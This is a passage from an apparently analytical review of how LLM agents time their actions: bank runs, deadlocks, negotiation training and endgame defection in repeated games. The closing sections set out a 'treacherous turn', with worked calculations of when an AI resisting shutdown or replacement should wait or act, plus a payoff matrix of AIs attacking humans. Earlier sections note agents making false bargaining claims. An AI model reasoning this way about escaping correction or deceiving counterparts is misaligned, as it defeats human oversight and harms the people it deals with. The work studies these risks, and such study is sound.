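This is consistent with the finding that LLM agents stay when the economy is strong. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank would survive if depositors coordinated but might fail if they didn't. These conditions resemble the middle range of the fund experiment, where LLM agents also disagreed. The bank's depositors also had to keep their money in the bank for 12 rounds, instead of making a single decision.

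The method used to choose the depositors' actions may have made failure more likely. Each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to pick its action at random. A depositor that reported 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, even though it strongly preferred to stay each time. If it could have chosen its action directly, it might never have withdrawn.

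In a similar test with a borrower and eight lenders, 83% of games ended in failure. The loans came due in stages, and each lender could demand repayment or extend its loan. In 26 of the 29 failures, the borrower defaulted before its first assets had paid out.

Agents did better in a crowdfunding game, where the danger was waiting too long. Fifteen backers had nine rounds to pledge 14 units, and the project failed to launch in only 23% of games. Pledges averaged 6.3 units after the first round, but hesitant backers could still join later, whereas each early withdrawal from the bank weakened it for everyone else.

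### Promises not to withdraw

Fu and colleagues then let depositors commit to staying, with the software enforcing their promises. They tested three arrangements:

- **Paid promises:** the bank offers depositors money to stay for a fixed period. They can't leave early, and the bank pays them only if it survives.
- **Unpaid agreements:** the bank asks depositors to stay without paying them. They can leave after giving one round's notice.
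- **Depositor coalitions:** depositors organise themselves and can see how much the group has committed. They can leave with notice but can't rejoin.

The table shows how many of each model's five games the bank survived:

| Model | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
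| GLM | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total, out of 35 | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |

Coalitions saved the most banks overall but barely helped the two GPT models. Unpaid agreements worked best in the lending game, where borrowers repaid everyone in 22 of 35 games, compared with 6 without promises.

Paid promises did worst in the bank game, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's debts. Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than compensation. But the arrangements also differed in who started them, what depositors could see and how easily they could leave, so the results don't isolate the effect of payment.

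Early commitments seemed to matter most. Across the games with promises, agents succeeded 82% of the time when they committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, but only 37% of the time when they committed 10% or less. This may be partly because models that commit early are also more willing to stay. Committed money also helps directly, since the software doesn't let agents withdraw it.

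Promises may have reassured other depositors too. With coalitions, depositors that had not joined reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing, while without promises the figure rose towards 53%. One Claude Sonnet 5 depositor put its own chance at only 5%, citing the absence of withdrawals and the software's verified total of committed money, which others could not quickly take back.

Less reliable information can have the opposite effect. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, simulated LLM depositors that could post messages and read each other's posts on a network modelled partly on Twitter activity during the bank failures of March 2023. More connections between depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were the same. The depositors could share their fears but could not commit to keeping their money in the bank.

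## How do agents time their actions when they share a task?

The bank depositors in the last section each had their own money to protect. Agents that share a goal have no reason to outlast or undercut each other, but they can still get the timing wrong. Two agents may reach for the same tool at once, or each may leave a job to the other.

### Five philosophers and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1965, is a puzzle about programs that share resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. To eat, a philosopher needs both the left and right forks.

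In the dining philosophers problem, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for someone else to put one down, nobody ever eats. Programmers call this a deadlock. If they all put their forks down and try again in the same way, they end up where they started. If they all hold back at the beginning, nobody eats either. The philosophers could eat if some of them behaved differently from the rest, but identical agents in identical positions tend to do the same thing.

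Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to LLM agents built on five models from 2025. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. In one version all five agents chose at once, and in the other they acted one at a time and could see the effects of earlier moves. The table shows how often games ended in deadlock, according to the version of the study revised in June 2026:

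| Agents | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

When the agents acted at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than a program that picked its actions at random, although the gap for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The random program had an advantage because its five copies rarely all did the same thing. The prompt named the puzzle, and the models had almost certainly been trained on its standard solutions, but a solution works only if every agent uses the same one.

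Taking turns removed the deadlocks for three of the five models. But in their deadlocked games, Claude's agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's agents in the same version. They held on to single forks while they waited or reached for forks that a neighbour was holding. This resembled a war of attrition in which nobody gives up, even though all five agents shared the goal of getting the group to eat.

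The turn-taking results are less clear than they look from the percentages. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say that a game also counted as deadlocked if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. But Gemini's groups averaged fewer than two meals among five philosophers, so under that rule many of their games should have counted as deadlocked, and none did. Claude's groups had a deadlock rate of 60% but ate slightly more on average than Gemini's. A rate of zero seems to mean only that the group never became completely stuck.

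### Talking before acting

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which deadlocked most often when everyone acted at once. One round of messages before each action barely helped, and the deadlock rate stayed at 87%. With three rounds it fell to zero, and with five it was 5%. In a single round, agents all announce their plans at the same moment, so their plans can clash just as their actions can in the game. Further rounds let them respond to each other and settle on different roles.

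In the three-round games, agents did what they had announced in their messages only 76% of the time, but that was enough to avoid deadlock. Letting agents remember the last three or five steps made no measurable difference.

A rule in the prompt worked as well as three rounds of discussion and needed no extra calls to the model. Under this rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. Two neighbours then often reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it waits empty-handed instead of holding a fork that someone else needs. The rule eliminated deadlocks and produced 0.73 meals per step, the most of any method tested with five agents, but it also distributed the meals least evenly. Telling agents to wait a turn or two at random also eliminated deadlocks, but produced only 0.28 meals per step because so much of the waiting was unnecessary.

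The deadlock rate also fell to 10% when ten Gemini agents played instead of five. A complete deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, and a larger group is more likely to include one that does something else.

### Why predicting the other agent may not help

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents avoid collisions by predicting each other. Two copies of the same model had to collect eight balls in at most ten steps, without communicating. In one version, an agent got a ball only if the other chose a different one. In another, both had to choose the same ball at the same time.

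When the agents had to choose different balls, copies that made no predictions kept colliding because both reconsidered in the same way after each collision. Labeling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help. With randomness in the model's output turned off, the pair never finished the task. The labels distinguished the agents but did not assign balls to them, and neither agent could see the other's choice before making its own.

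Predicting each other's choices helped the agents somewhat, but the predictions were least accurate when the agents needed them most. Agents predicted correctly more than 90% of the time when both had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different balls. An agent that predicts its copy's choice will change its plan in response, and the copy will do the same, so both predictions will be wrong.

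Hasan and BusiReddyGari had more success with a prompt that told agents to think about their neighbours. It cut Gemini's deadlock rate to 5%. But the prompt also advised agents to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab a fork at once, so prediction may not explain the whole drop.

Yuan and colleagues instead told each agent to plan how the whole team should divide the work and then do its own part. Ann, as Leader, might start from the left end of the row while Ben, as Follower, starts from the right. Across all their ball-collecting, survey and household tasks, this raised the success rate from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6%. It works because similar agents tend to make the same plan. Agents built on different models might divide the work differently, although Yuan and colleagues expect their plans to converge as the task goes on.

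### Who should go first?

Even when a team agrees to take turns, the order of those turns can change how well the team does. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the payoffs below, where we call the players Ann and Ben.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
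| Ann: bottom | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If Ann moves first, she knows that Ben will answer top with left and bottom with right, so she chooses top and each earns 40. If Ben moves first, Ann will choose bottom whatever he does, so he chooses right and each earns 20. They also earn 20 each if they move at the same time.

Both players want Ann to lead, unlike in the game of ballet and boxing, where each wanted to lead. No one would need to assign the order, because if each player announced in advance whether to act early or late, Ann would never do worse by acting early and Ben would never do worse by waiting. As with any commitment, this works only if Ann can't switch afterwards, in this case to bottom, which would get her 80.

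In larger problems, the best order may be hard to see and may change during the task. Liu and colleagues trained one program to choose the order based on the current situation. Other programs then acted in that order, each given the moves made before its own. This method outperformed the existing methods they compared it with in tests that included controlling simulated robots. The programs learned by trial and error and were not language models, so although the result shows that a good order is worth finding, it doesn't show that an LLM agent could find one.

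### Leaving it to someone else

When a job needs only one agent, every agent may wait for another to do it. This resembles the bystander effect in psychology, in which a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) reports a version of this effect in language models, based on 22,500 interactions. The experiment tested whether a model gives up its own answer, not whether it waits. The model had to find an ID by linking three facts scattered through a long log, and the prompt always included a wrong ID as a preliminary guess. In most conditions, the prompt also said that one or more other models, called auditors, would check the answer, though these auditors existed only in the prompt. When there were two or more, the prompt added that they had all agreed on the wrong ID.

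The table shows how often each model gave the right ID when the surrounding text came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants:

| Auditors in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| One, no stated view | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Two, agreeing on the wrong ID | 43% | 59% | 100% |
| Three, agreeing on the wrong ID | 50% | 76% | 100% |
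| Five, agreeing on the wrong ID | 53% | 76% | 100% |

The drop came when the auditors agreed on a wrong answer, so it looks more like conformity than a bystander effect, in which agents leave the work to others. A bystander effect should also grow with group size, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better with five auditors than with two. That comparison is rough because the mix of auditors also changed.

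One result is closer to a real bystander effect. With surrounding text from ordinary conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt mentioned a single auditor with no stated view. It adopted the wrong ID in only 7% of these cases. Shehata and Li describe the other failures as disengagement from the task. GPT-5.4 may have left the work to the auditor, but we can't tell from this experiment, because the model had only one chance to reply and no auditor ever acted.

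A better test would give several agents a chore that any of them could do, but that leaves whoever does it worse off, and measure whether larger groups take longer to start. The presence of other agents can also shorten waiting. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, agents that could see each other's messages gave up waiting for the marshmallow reward sooner than isolated agents.

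### Deciding when to speak

In a group conversation, agents share the time available for talking. Speaking too early can reveal a plan, and staying silent can look suspicious. Both risks matter in the game Mafia, where a hidden minority tries to avoid detection while the players vote each day on whom to remove.

The Mafia agent that Eckhaus and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B first decided whether to speak and only then composed a message. In 21 games with people, it sent an average of 4.28 messages per daytime discussion, compared with 4.54 for a human player, and waited about as long between messages as people did. Much of this similarity came from the design, because the software steered the agent towards its share of the messages and delayed each one by a second per word to imitate typing.

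The most talkative players were the most likely to lose the vote, which Eckhaus and colleagues take as support for keeping the agent's share of the conversation close to average. But players may also talk more to defend themselves against accusations. The agent blended in less well than Eckhaus and colleagues suggest, since people picked it out 59.6% of the time, compared with about 15% expected from guessing among the other players. Its messages were more than twice as long as theirs, so people may have recognized it by its wording even if its timing didn't reveal it.

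If an agent decides whether to speak before working out what to say, it can't choose to hold back a particular accusation. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) reversed that order for Werewolf, a game closely related to Mafia. Its October 2026 agent, built on GPT-5.6 Luna, first wrote several private ideas for what to say, then scored them from 1 to 5, considering factors such as timing and whether speaking would leak a secret.

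When no particular player was due to speak, the agent voiced its best idea only if it scored at least 4. It interrupted another player's turn only if the idea scored at least 4.3. It always answered when another player addressed it directly. The agent stored its private ideas, so it could save an accusation for a better moment. Each agent could speak only four times a day and kept the last message to announce its vote, which gave it another reason to be selective.

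Ten people watched recordings of 60 games, half of them with simpler agents that decided when to speak partly at random. They rated the new agents' timing at 3.9 out of 7 and the simpler agents' at 3.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four people preferred the simpler agents overall, three preferred the new ones, and three had no preference. The study doesn't report whether holding ideas back helped an agent win.

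The most common complaint about the new agents was that they failed to answer direct questions, even when an answer could have cleared them of suspicion. Tanaka and colleagues attributed this to slow software, which called the model five times before each message. Other players may therefore have mistaken the delay for strategic silence.

The Werewolf agents had the same problem as the philosophers. They were all set to consider speaking after ten seconds of silence, so Tanaka and colleagues added a small random delay for each agent to keep them from all starting at once. Even then, two agents in one game sent messages 0.2 seconds apart, and the second agent had not taken the first one's message into account.

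### When thinking takes time

An agent that reasons for longer usually makes better decisions, but it also makes them later. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of this delay in a video game about defusing a bomb. One agent can see the bomb and the other has the instructions. They have to talk while a clock runs down, and either can choose to wait.

Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each played ten missions with a copy of themselves, and none defused a multi-puzzle bomb in real time. Pairs of people completed 2.8 of the same ten missions on average. The models played without extended reasoning because it often took about a minute per turn in early trials.

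On simpler bombs with a single puzzle, the models succeeded 9.5% of the time with the clock running and 24.4% when it paused while they thought. Gemini did best with the clock running, at 14.5% to Claude's 12.7%, but Claude did best with it paused, at 39.1% to Gemini's 20.9%. The agents also took turns in the paused version, so some of the improvement may have come from the fixed order of play. Time pressure was not the only problem, since the models still failed about three-quarters of the time without it.

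Training can teach a model to judge how long to think. In November 2026, Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two games that keep moving while the player thinks: Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road, and Snake. They made three changes to ordinary training:

- The game ran in real time during training.
- New observations reached the model while it was still reasoning.
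- The game started slowly and gradually sped up.

The table shows how often three versions of the model won a Frogger task that they had not seen in training. The columns give the number of tokens the model could generate before the traffic moved:

| Training | 400 tokens | 200 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game pauses while the model thinks | 49.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 97.2% | 27.8% | 24.2% |
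| New real-time method | 94.6% | 91.8% | 69.3% |

The model that trained on a paused game never made a bad move here, but cars hit it while it was thinking. The model with a fixed limit always moved in time, but often moved into traffic. The new method reduced both kinds of error. Averaged across all tasks and speeds, it earned 33% more reward on familiar tasks and 55% more on new ones than the best method without real-time training.

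Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model, in simple games without other players. In the frog game, a car doesn't change course when the frog hesitates, but another agent may use the delay to move first or may infer something from it. The training therefore taught the model when to stop thinking, but not when to move before another agent or wait for it.

### When replies arrive late

Slow connections can also change how agents treat each other. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, had pairs of agents choose every second for a minute whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent earned 3 points a second if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 5 if it alone defected. Each choice took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay.

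Suppose Ann defects and Ben retaliates as soon as he sees it. With a five-second delay, she earns 2 extra points a second for about five seconds before his response takes effect, but with no delay she gains almost nothing. As these incentives suggest, agents running on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated less when the delay was 5 or 10 seconds than when there was none. But cooperation partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds, even though the longer delays should have made defecting more tempting.

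Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that long delays break up cycles of defection and retaliation. Another possible explanation is that the games were short. With a 20-second delay, nothing the agents chose in the last 20 seconds could take effect before the game ended. The agents also saw a record of only the last 15 seconds, so by the time retaliation arrived, the defection that caused it had dropped out of the record. The recovery may not appear in other settings, because each condition had only ten games and every agent's prompt gave it the same highly agreeable personality.

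Nishimoto and colleagues say that the agents exploited the delay without being told to. But in the example they quote, the agent noticed that its opponent "didn't retaliate against my defection" and defected again because it mistook the effect of the delay for patience, although its prompt had mentioned the delay.

### Do early speakers get their way?

If a group listens most to whoever speaks first, its members have a reason to speak before they are ready. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) studied groups of LLM agents that proposed laws and voted on them over five rounds, using ten older open models such as Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1. They report that the first proposer's rule won 12% of the time in groups that mixed models and 25% in groups of a single model. They conclude that first movers have more influence when all the agents are alike.

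Group size explains most of that difference. The mixed groups had ten agents and the single-model groups had five, so if every vote produced a winner, a randomly chosen proposer would win about 10% of the time in mixed groups and 20% in single-model groups. The reported rates amount to about three wins in 24 mixed games, where chance would give two or three, and about ten wins in 40 single-model games, where chance would give eight.

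The experiment also had no real first mover. Every agent made a proposal in every round before anyone voted, so no agent had to respond to a proposal that had already been made. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment is better evidence that early choices influence later ones, because later agents could see earlier recommendations. To test whether a proposal is more likely to win if it is heard first, researchers could give the same proposal to different agents and vary only when the others hear it.

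## What happens when agents are trained to wait?

In the last section, agents' prompts, the software that ran them, or habits from general training mostly determined when they acted. Developers can also train patience directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. How patient the model becomes depends on when rewards arrive and how much late rewards count.

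### How training sets an agent's patience

When developers train an agent, they usually choose a discount factor, which works as it does in bargaining. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive a general rule for agents trained this way. An agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than discounting shrinks it, and act when the two rates become equal.

Suppose a reward starts at zero and grows by one point per step until the agent takes it. After 20 steps, one more step adds 5% to the reward, which is about what an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 loses by waiting that step, so it should take the reward at about step 20. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should wait until about step 100.

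Risk can produce the same behaviour as impatience. If there is a 5% chance at each step that the reward will vanish, an agent that doesn't discount should also act at about step 20. An observer who sees an agent act early therefore can't tell whether it cares little about the future or doubts that it will get the reward.

Many training tasks give a single reward at the end. If the developer doesn't discount that reward or penalize each step, an extra round of bargaining lowers the agent's expected reward only if it puts the deal at risk.

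### Rewarding an agent for waiting

A developer can also reward waiting itself. In *Let it Cook* (August 2026), Watson, Krishna and colleagues trained agents to wait as much as possible without doing worse at their tasks. An agent could commit to doing nothing for a fixed number of steps, during which it neither observed nor decided anything. The agents were small programs, not language models.

The method estimates how well the task will go after each action and how many more decisions the agent will have to make. It discards every action whose task estimate is more than a small tolerance below the best. It then picks the remaining action that requires the fewest decisions, so the preference for waiting only affects the choice between actions that are about equally good for the task.

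In a cooking game, the soup took 18 steps to cook, but the trained agent waited for only two five-step periods. It used the rest of the time to fetch a dish, and finished in 33 steps. Any plan with a 15-step wait would have taken at least 37 steps.

The usual alternative is to add the two rewards together, with a weight on waiting. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step and an extra amount, the weight, for each decision. The 33-step plan needs 25 decisions, while a 37-step plan with one 15-step wait needs 23. With any weight above 2, the agent would prefer the slower plan and serve the soup late. Watson and colleagues tried eight weights in each environment. The best weight did about as well as their own method, which doesn't require searching for a weight.

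How much a program could wait without doing worse depended on the task. When Watson and colleagues added waiting to programs that already played Pong and balanced a pole perfectly, they still got perfect scores while waiting more than half the time. In another task, a car had to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and even short waits slowed it down.

The agent learns nothing while it waits, so this is not strategic waiting. Watson and colleagues also expect the method to work well only when the agent can see everything relevant, such as how long the soup has left to cook. A negotiator can't see how close the other side is to giving in. The rule also protects only what the task reward measures, so if a negotiating agent's reward ignored the other side's time, the agent would receive no penalty for keeping a person waiting.

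### Training small models to hold out

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to bargain on a user's behalf. Their method, SocialRL, gives one reward at the end of each negotiation, based on how good the result is for the user. The reward is zero if time runs out, but there is no penalty for using more rounds.

They trained a separate copy for each of six tasks. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the same as GPT-5.2's 0.613 but below GPT-5.5's 0.708. The largest gain was in a simulated marketplace, from 0.174 to 0.838, and the smallest was in dividing camping supplies, from 0.476 to 0.503.

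For the task of buying items from Craigslist listings, the model first imitated example negotiations and then learned by reinforcement. The table converts its average offers into dollars for an item listed at $275 that the buyer hopes to get for $209:

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 212 | 232 | 236 | 239 |
| After imitation | 129 | 189 | 204 | 205 |
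| After reinforcement learning | 111 | 161 | 194 | 210 |

The final buyer took four offers to reach its target, which the untrained buyer passed with its first. Most of this difference came from the final buyer's lower opening offer. Hua and colleagues describe the final buyer as conceding more slowly, but it raised its offers by 99 dollars along the way, compared with 27 for the untrained buyer.

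The trained buyer also sounded firmer. Phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 3% of the untrained buyer's messages. For the trained buyer, the study gives two counts, 23% and 13.3%. In job negotiations, the share rose from 2% to 43% after training. These phrases are not commitments, because the agent can still make another offer. The trained buyer also made some false arguments, citing market prices it had no way of knowing.

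Training did not make negotiations much longer. Craigslist negotiations rose from 4.1 to 4.6 turns, and job negotiations fell from 4.6 to 3.8. Much of the gain may have come from keeping information private. In the marketplace, the untrained buyer revealed its budget or reservation price in 62% of its opening messages, and after training it almost never did.

Holding out may have increased agreements in one task, but it reduced them in another. When agents divided books, hats and balls, 0.5% of negotiations ended without a deal after reinforcement learning, compared with 4.5% for a version that had only imitated examples. In a meeting-scheduling task, the share of negotiations that ended with a meeting fell from 92% to 74%. The 92% comes from a model trained on the marketplace task, which Hua and colleagues used as a stand-in for the untrained model.

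The meetings that did take place suited the user better. The share of negotiations that secured the user's favourite slot rose from 16% to 38%, and the share that scored zero fell from 63% to 35%. But the worst available slot and no meeting both scored zero, so an agent lost no points by refusing the worst slot. A user who would rather meet at a bad time than not meet would want a different reward.

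What a model learned about holding out on one task did not always help it on others. Training on Craigslist listings raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on meetings lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167.

### Stalling people who can't afford to wait

In Rubinstein's model, the side that loses less from delay gets most of the money. An agent loses almost nothing by waiting, whereas a person may need a refund or an insurance payment this week.

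Tannira and Bettencourt show why delay can hurt poorer people more. In one of their models, a person needs a minimum amount to live on, and uncertainty about a later payment makes that payment worth less to them, especially when they are close to the minimum. If the minimum is 900 a month, someone with 1,000 is about seven times as sensitive to this uncertainty as someone with 3,000. The poorer person will accept a bad offer sooner, even if both care about the future equally.

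An agent could learn to stall without being told to. If some people give in when replies are slow, and the reward depends only on the final terms, training will reinforce slow replies. Economists have modelled the advantage of patience, and Liang and Xu observed a weaker version of it between LLM agents. No study appears to have shown an LLM agent stalling a person who was losing something by waiting. An experiment could test this by reducing a participant's payment every minute while leaving the agent's reward unchanged. Developers could reduce the incentive to stall by subtracting whatever the other side loses by waiting from the agent's reward.

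### Waiting for someone else to find out

Agents may also wait for others to risk losing reward to get information. In an example adapted from Tannira and Bettencourt, Ann earns 0.5 points per step with a familiar method. A new method has a 20% chance of working, and one try is enough to find out whether it does. If it works, it earns 1 point per step, and otherwise it earns nothing.

Ann loses an average of 0.3 points on the try itself, because she gives up 0.5 points for a 20% chance of 1. She then gains an average of 0.1 points in every later step. Trying is worthwhile only if her discount factor is above 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains have a present value of 0.9 points, so her average net gain is 0.6 points.

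If Ben can try the method too and they can see each other's results, Ann would rather he did it, because she would then get the 0.9 without trying the method herself. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each tries it with a probability of one in six per step, so the chance that at least one of them does is 31% per step. With ten agents, that chance falls to 18%, even though the information would help more of them.

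The problem comes from Ann and Ben sharing the result but not the cost, rather than from patience. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would each try 24% of the time, because a patient agent gains less from putting off the cost.

For LLM agents, this risk has so far appeared only in formal models. The nearest evidence comes from a repeated volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one player bears a cost. Shi and colleagues report that groups of Claude agents and groups of Llama agents both averaged −5 points in the first round. The Llama agents then averaged close to zero, while the Claude agents lost points in every round. The agents may have been waiting for each other to volunteer, but average payoffs don't show who held back, and volunteering is not the same as paying for information.

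### Cooperating until the last round

Researchers have directly observed agents that cooperate until nobody can punish them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, and 5 for defecting alone, the same payoffs as in Nishimoto and colleagues' experiment with delayed replies.

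Defecting always earns more within a single round, so the only reason to cooperate is to influence later rounds. No rounds follow the tenth, so players who reason backwards from it should defect throughout. But people often cooperate early on, and 10–20% still cooperate in the final round.

The table shows how often three of the models cooperated:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% |
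| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also dropped to zero in round ten. All these models are older than the strongest models available in December 2026.

The results don't establish Affonso's claim that the Gemini models are "strategic exploiters" that build up trust in order to abuse it. The prompt stated the number of rounds, so a model could cooperate in good faith for nine rounds and then notice in the tenth that defecting would score higher. The written reasoning mentioned trust and reputation until round nine and defection only in round ten, which fits either explanation. Claude's behaviour also doesn't show that it values cooperation for its own sake, since Affonso can't rule out that it didn't reason backwards from the last round.

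*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found a similar pattern in a market where two sellers each chose how much to produce and earned the most together at 3.75 units each. One agent raised its output to 4.5 units in the next-to-last round, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable response to a rival producing 4.5.

Hiding the end of the game may prevent this. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), agents played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many there would be, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differ in other ways. But it agrees with theory, which shows that with Affonso's payoffs, two agents that respond to any defection by defecting forever can sustain cooperation if there is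 always at least a 50% chance of another round.

### Behaving well until misbehaviour would succeed

A more serious possibility is that an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own goals once it is strong enough to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that an AI whose goals conflict with those of the people in charge would undermine its own goals by revealing the conflict while they could still modify it or shut it down.

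In the simplest version, the AI cares only about whether it eventually succeeds. It gains by waiting if

chance that it is still in place × later chance of success > chance of success now.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 40% chance if it acts in a year. It should wait only if it expects a better than 12.5% chance (0.05 / 0.40) of surviving the year with its goals intact. That threshold corresponds to about a 16% chance each month of being replaced or having its goals changed, so even an AI that expected frequent replacement might wait.

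The incentive to wait weakens as progress slows. If the AI has a 40% chance of success now and would have only a 45% chance after another year, it should wait only if its chance of getting through that year without being replaced is above 89%. This is Tannira and Bettencourt's rule again, with the chance of success as the growing reward and replacement as the danger.

The comparison leaves out the value of cooperating. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI and failure is worth 0. If it could get something worth 50 by cooperating indefinitely, it would not act even with a 40% chance of success, because that chance is worth only 40. The comparison also leaves out anything the AI would lose by failing, and the possibility that it could get part of what it wants by asking or trading.

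Several conditions must hold before an AI would reason this way. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success 500 steps away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one. But a language model's plans, if it has any, don't necessarily follow the discount factor its developers used in training.

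The AI must also expect the threat of modification to end, according to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The AI could be wrong about this and still wait, or it could act when it mistakenly thinks the threat has passed.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that Bostrom's definition of a treacherous turn also covers an AI whose early good behaviour was not part of any strategy. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* describes an AI that does not decide to take over until it realises it can. The calculation above would not predict when such an AI would act, because the AI never compared acting now with acting later.

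The full pattern has been argued for but not observed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn through reinforcement learning in simple environments that contained an observer and rewarded such a turn, but none emerged. This is weak evidence about LLM agents, because a program that learns by trial and error must perform the whole sequence by chance before it can learn from it, while a language model could work it out by reasoning.

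### Why replacement might make an AI act early

Developers often replace models, and further training could change a model's goals. An AI that expected to be replaced or have its goals changed soon might act while its chance of success was still low.

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that earns a fixed reward each step but may be shut down. It can act to remove that danger permanently by giving up some reward once. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, its expected future reward is worth about 50 steps' reward if it cooperates and 99, minus the reward it gives up, if it acts. It should therefore act if it would give up less than about 49 steps' reward. If the chance of shutdown were 0.1%, the threshold would fall to about 8.

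In this model the AI acts immediately or never. Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds, so waiting adds danger without improving the AI's chance of success. The conclusion therefore doesn't apply to an AI whose chance of success is growing quickly.

In the earlier example, an AI with a 10% chance of surviving the year would do better to act now, with a 5% chance of success, than to wait for an overall chance of 4%. Early attempts would be weaker and might warn people of the danger. But each replacement could face the same choice. If ten models in a row each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, and people learned nothing from the failures, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

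Replacement might also matter less to an AI than this argument assumes. If it expected its successor to have similar goals, it could leave the attempt to the successor.

### Changing the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making cooperation more valuable to AIs. They argue that owners will want to replace an AI whose goals differ even partly from their own, and that the AI will therefore want to resist. They represent the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a human "attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AI:

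| | AIs: attack | AIs: leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans: leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, may not help, because humans lose whatever the AIs gain. AIs may also doubt that humans would keep their promise of protection as AIs became more powerful.

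Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans might trade computing power for medical discoveries, for example, and both sides would gain. Suppose an attack by either side would end all trade. Peace then becomes an equilibrium if future trade is worth at least 2,000 to each side, because the 3,000 from peace plus the 2,000 from trade matches the 5,000 from a surprise attack. In this simplified version, mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, so peace holds only if each side expects the other to keep it.

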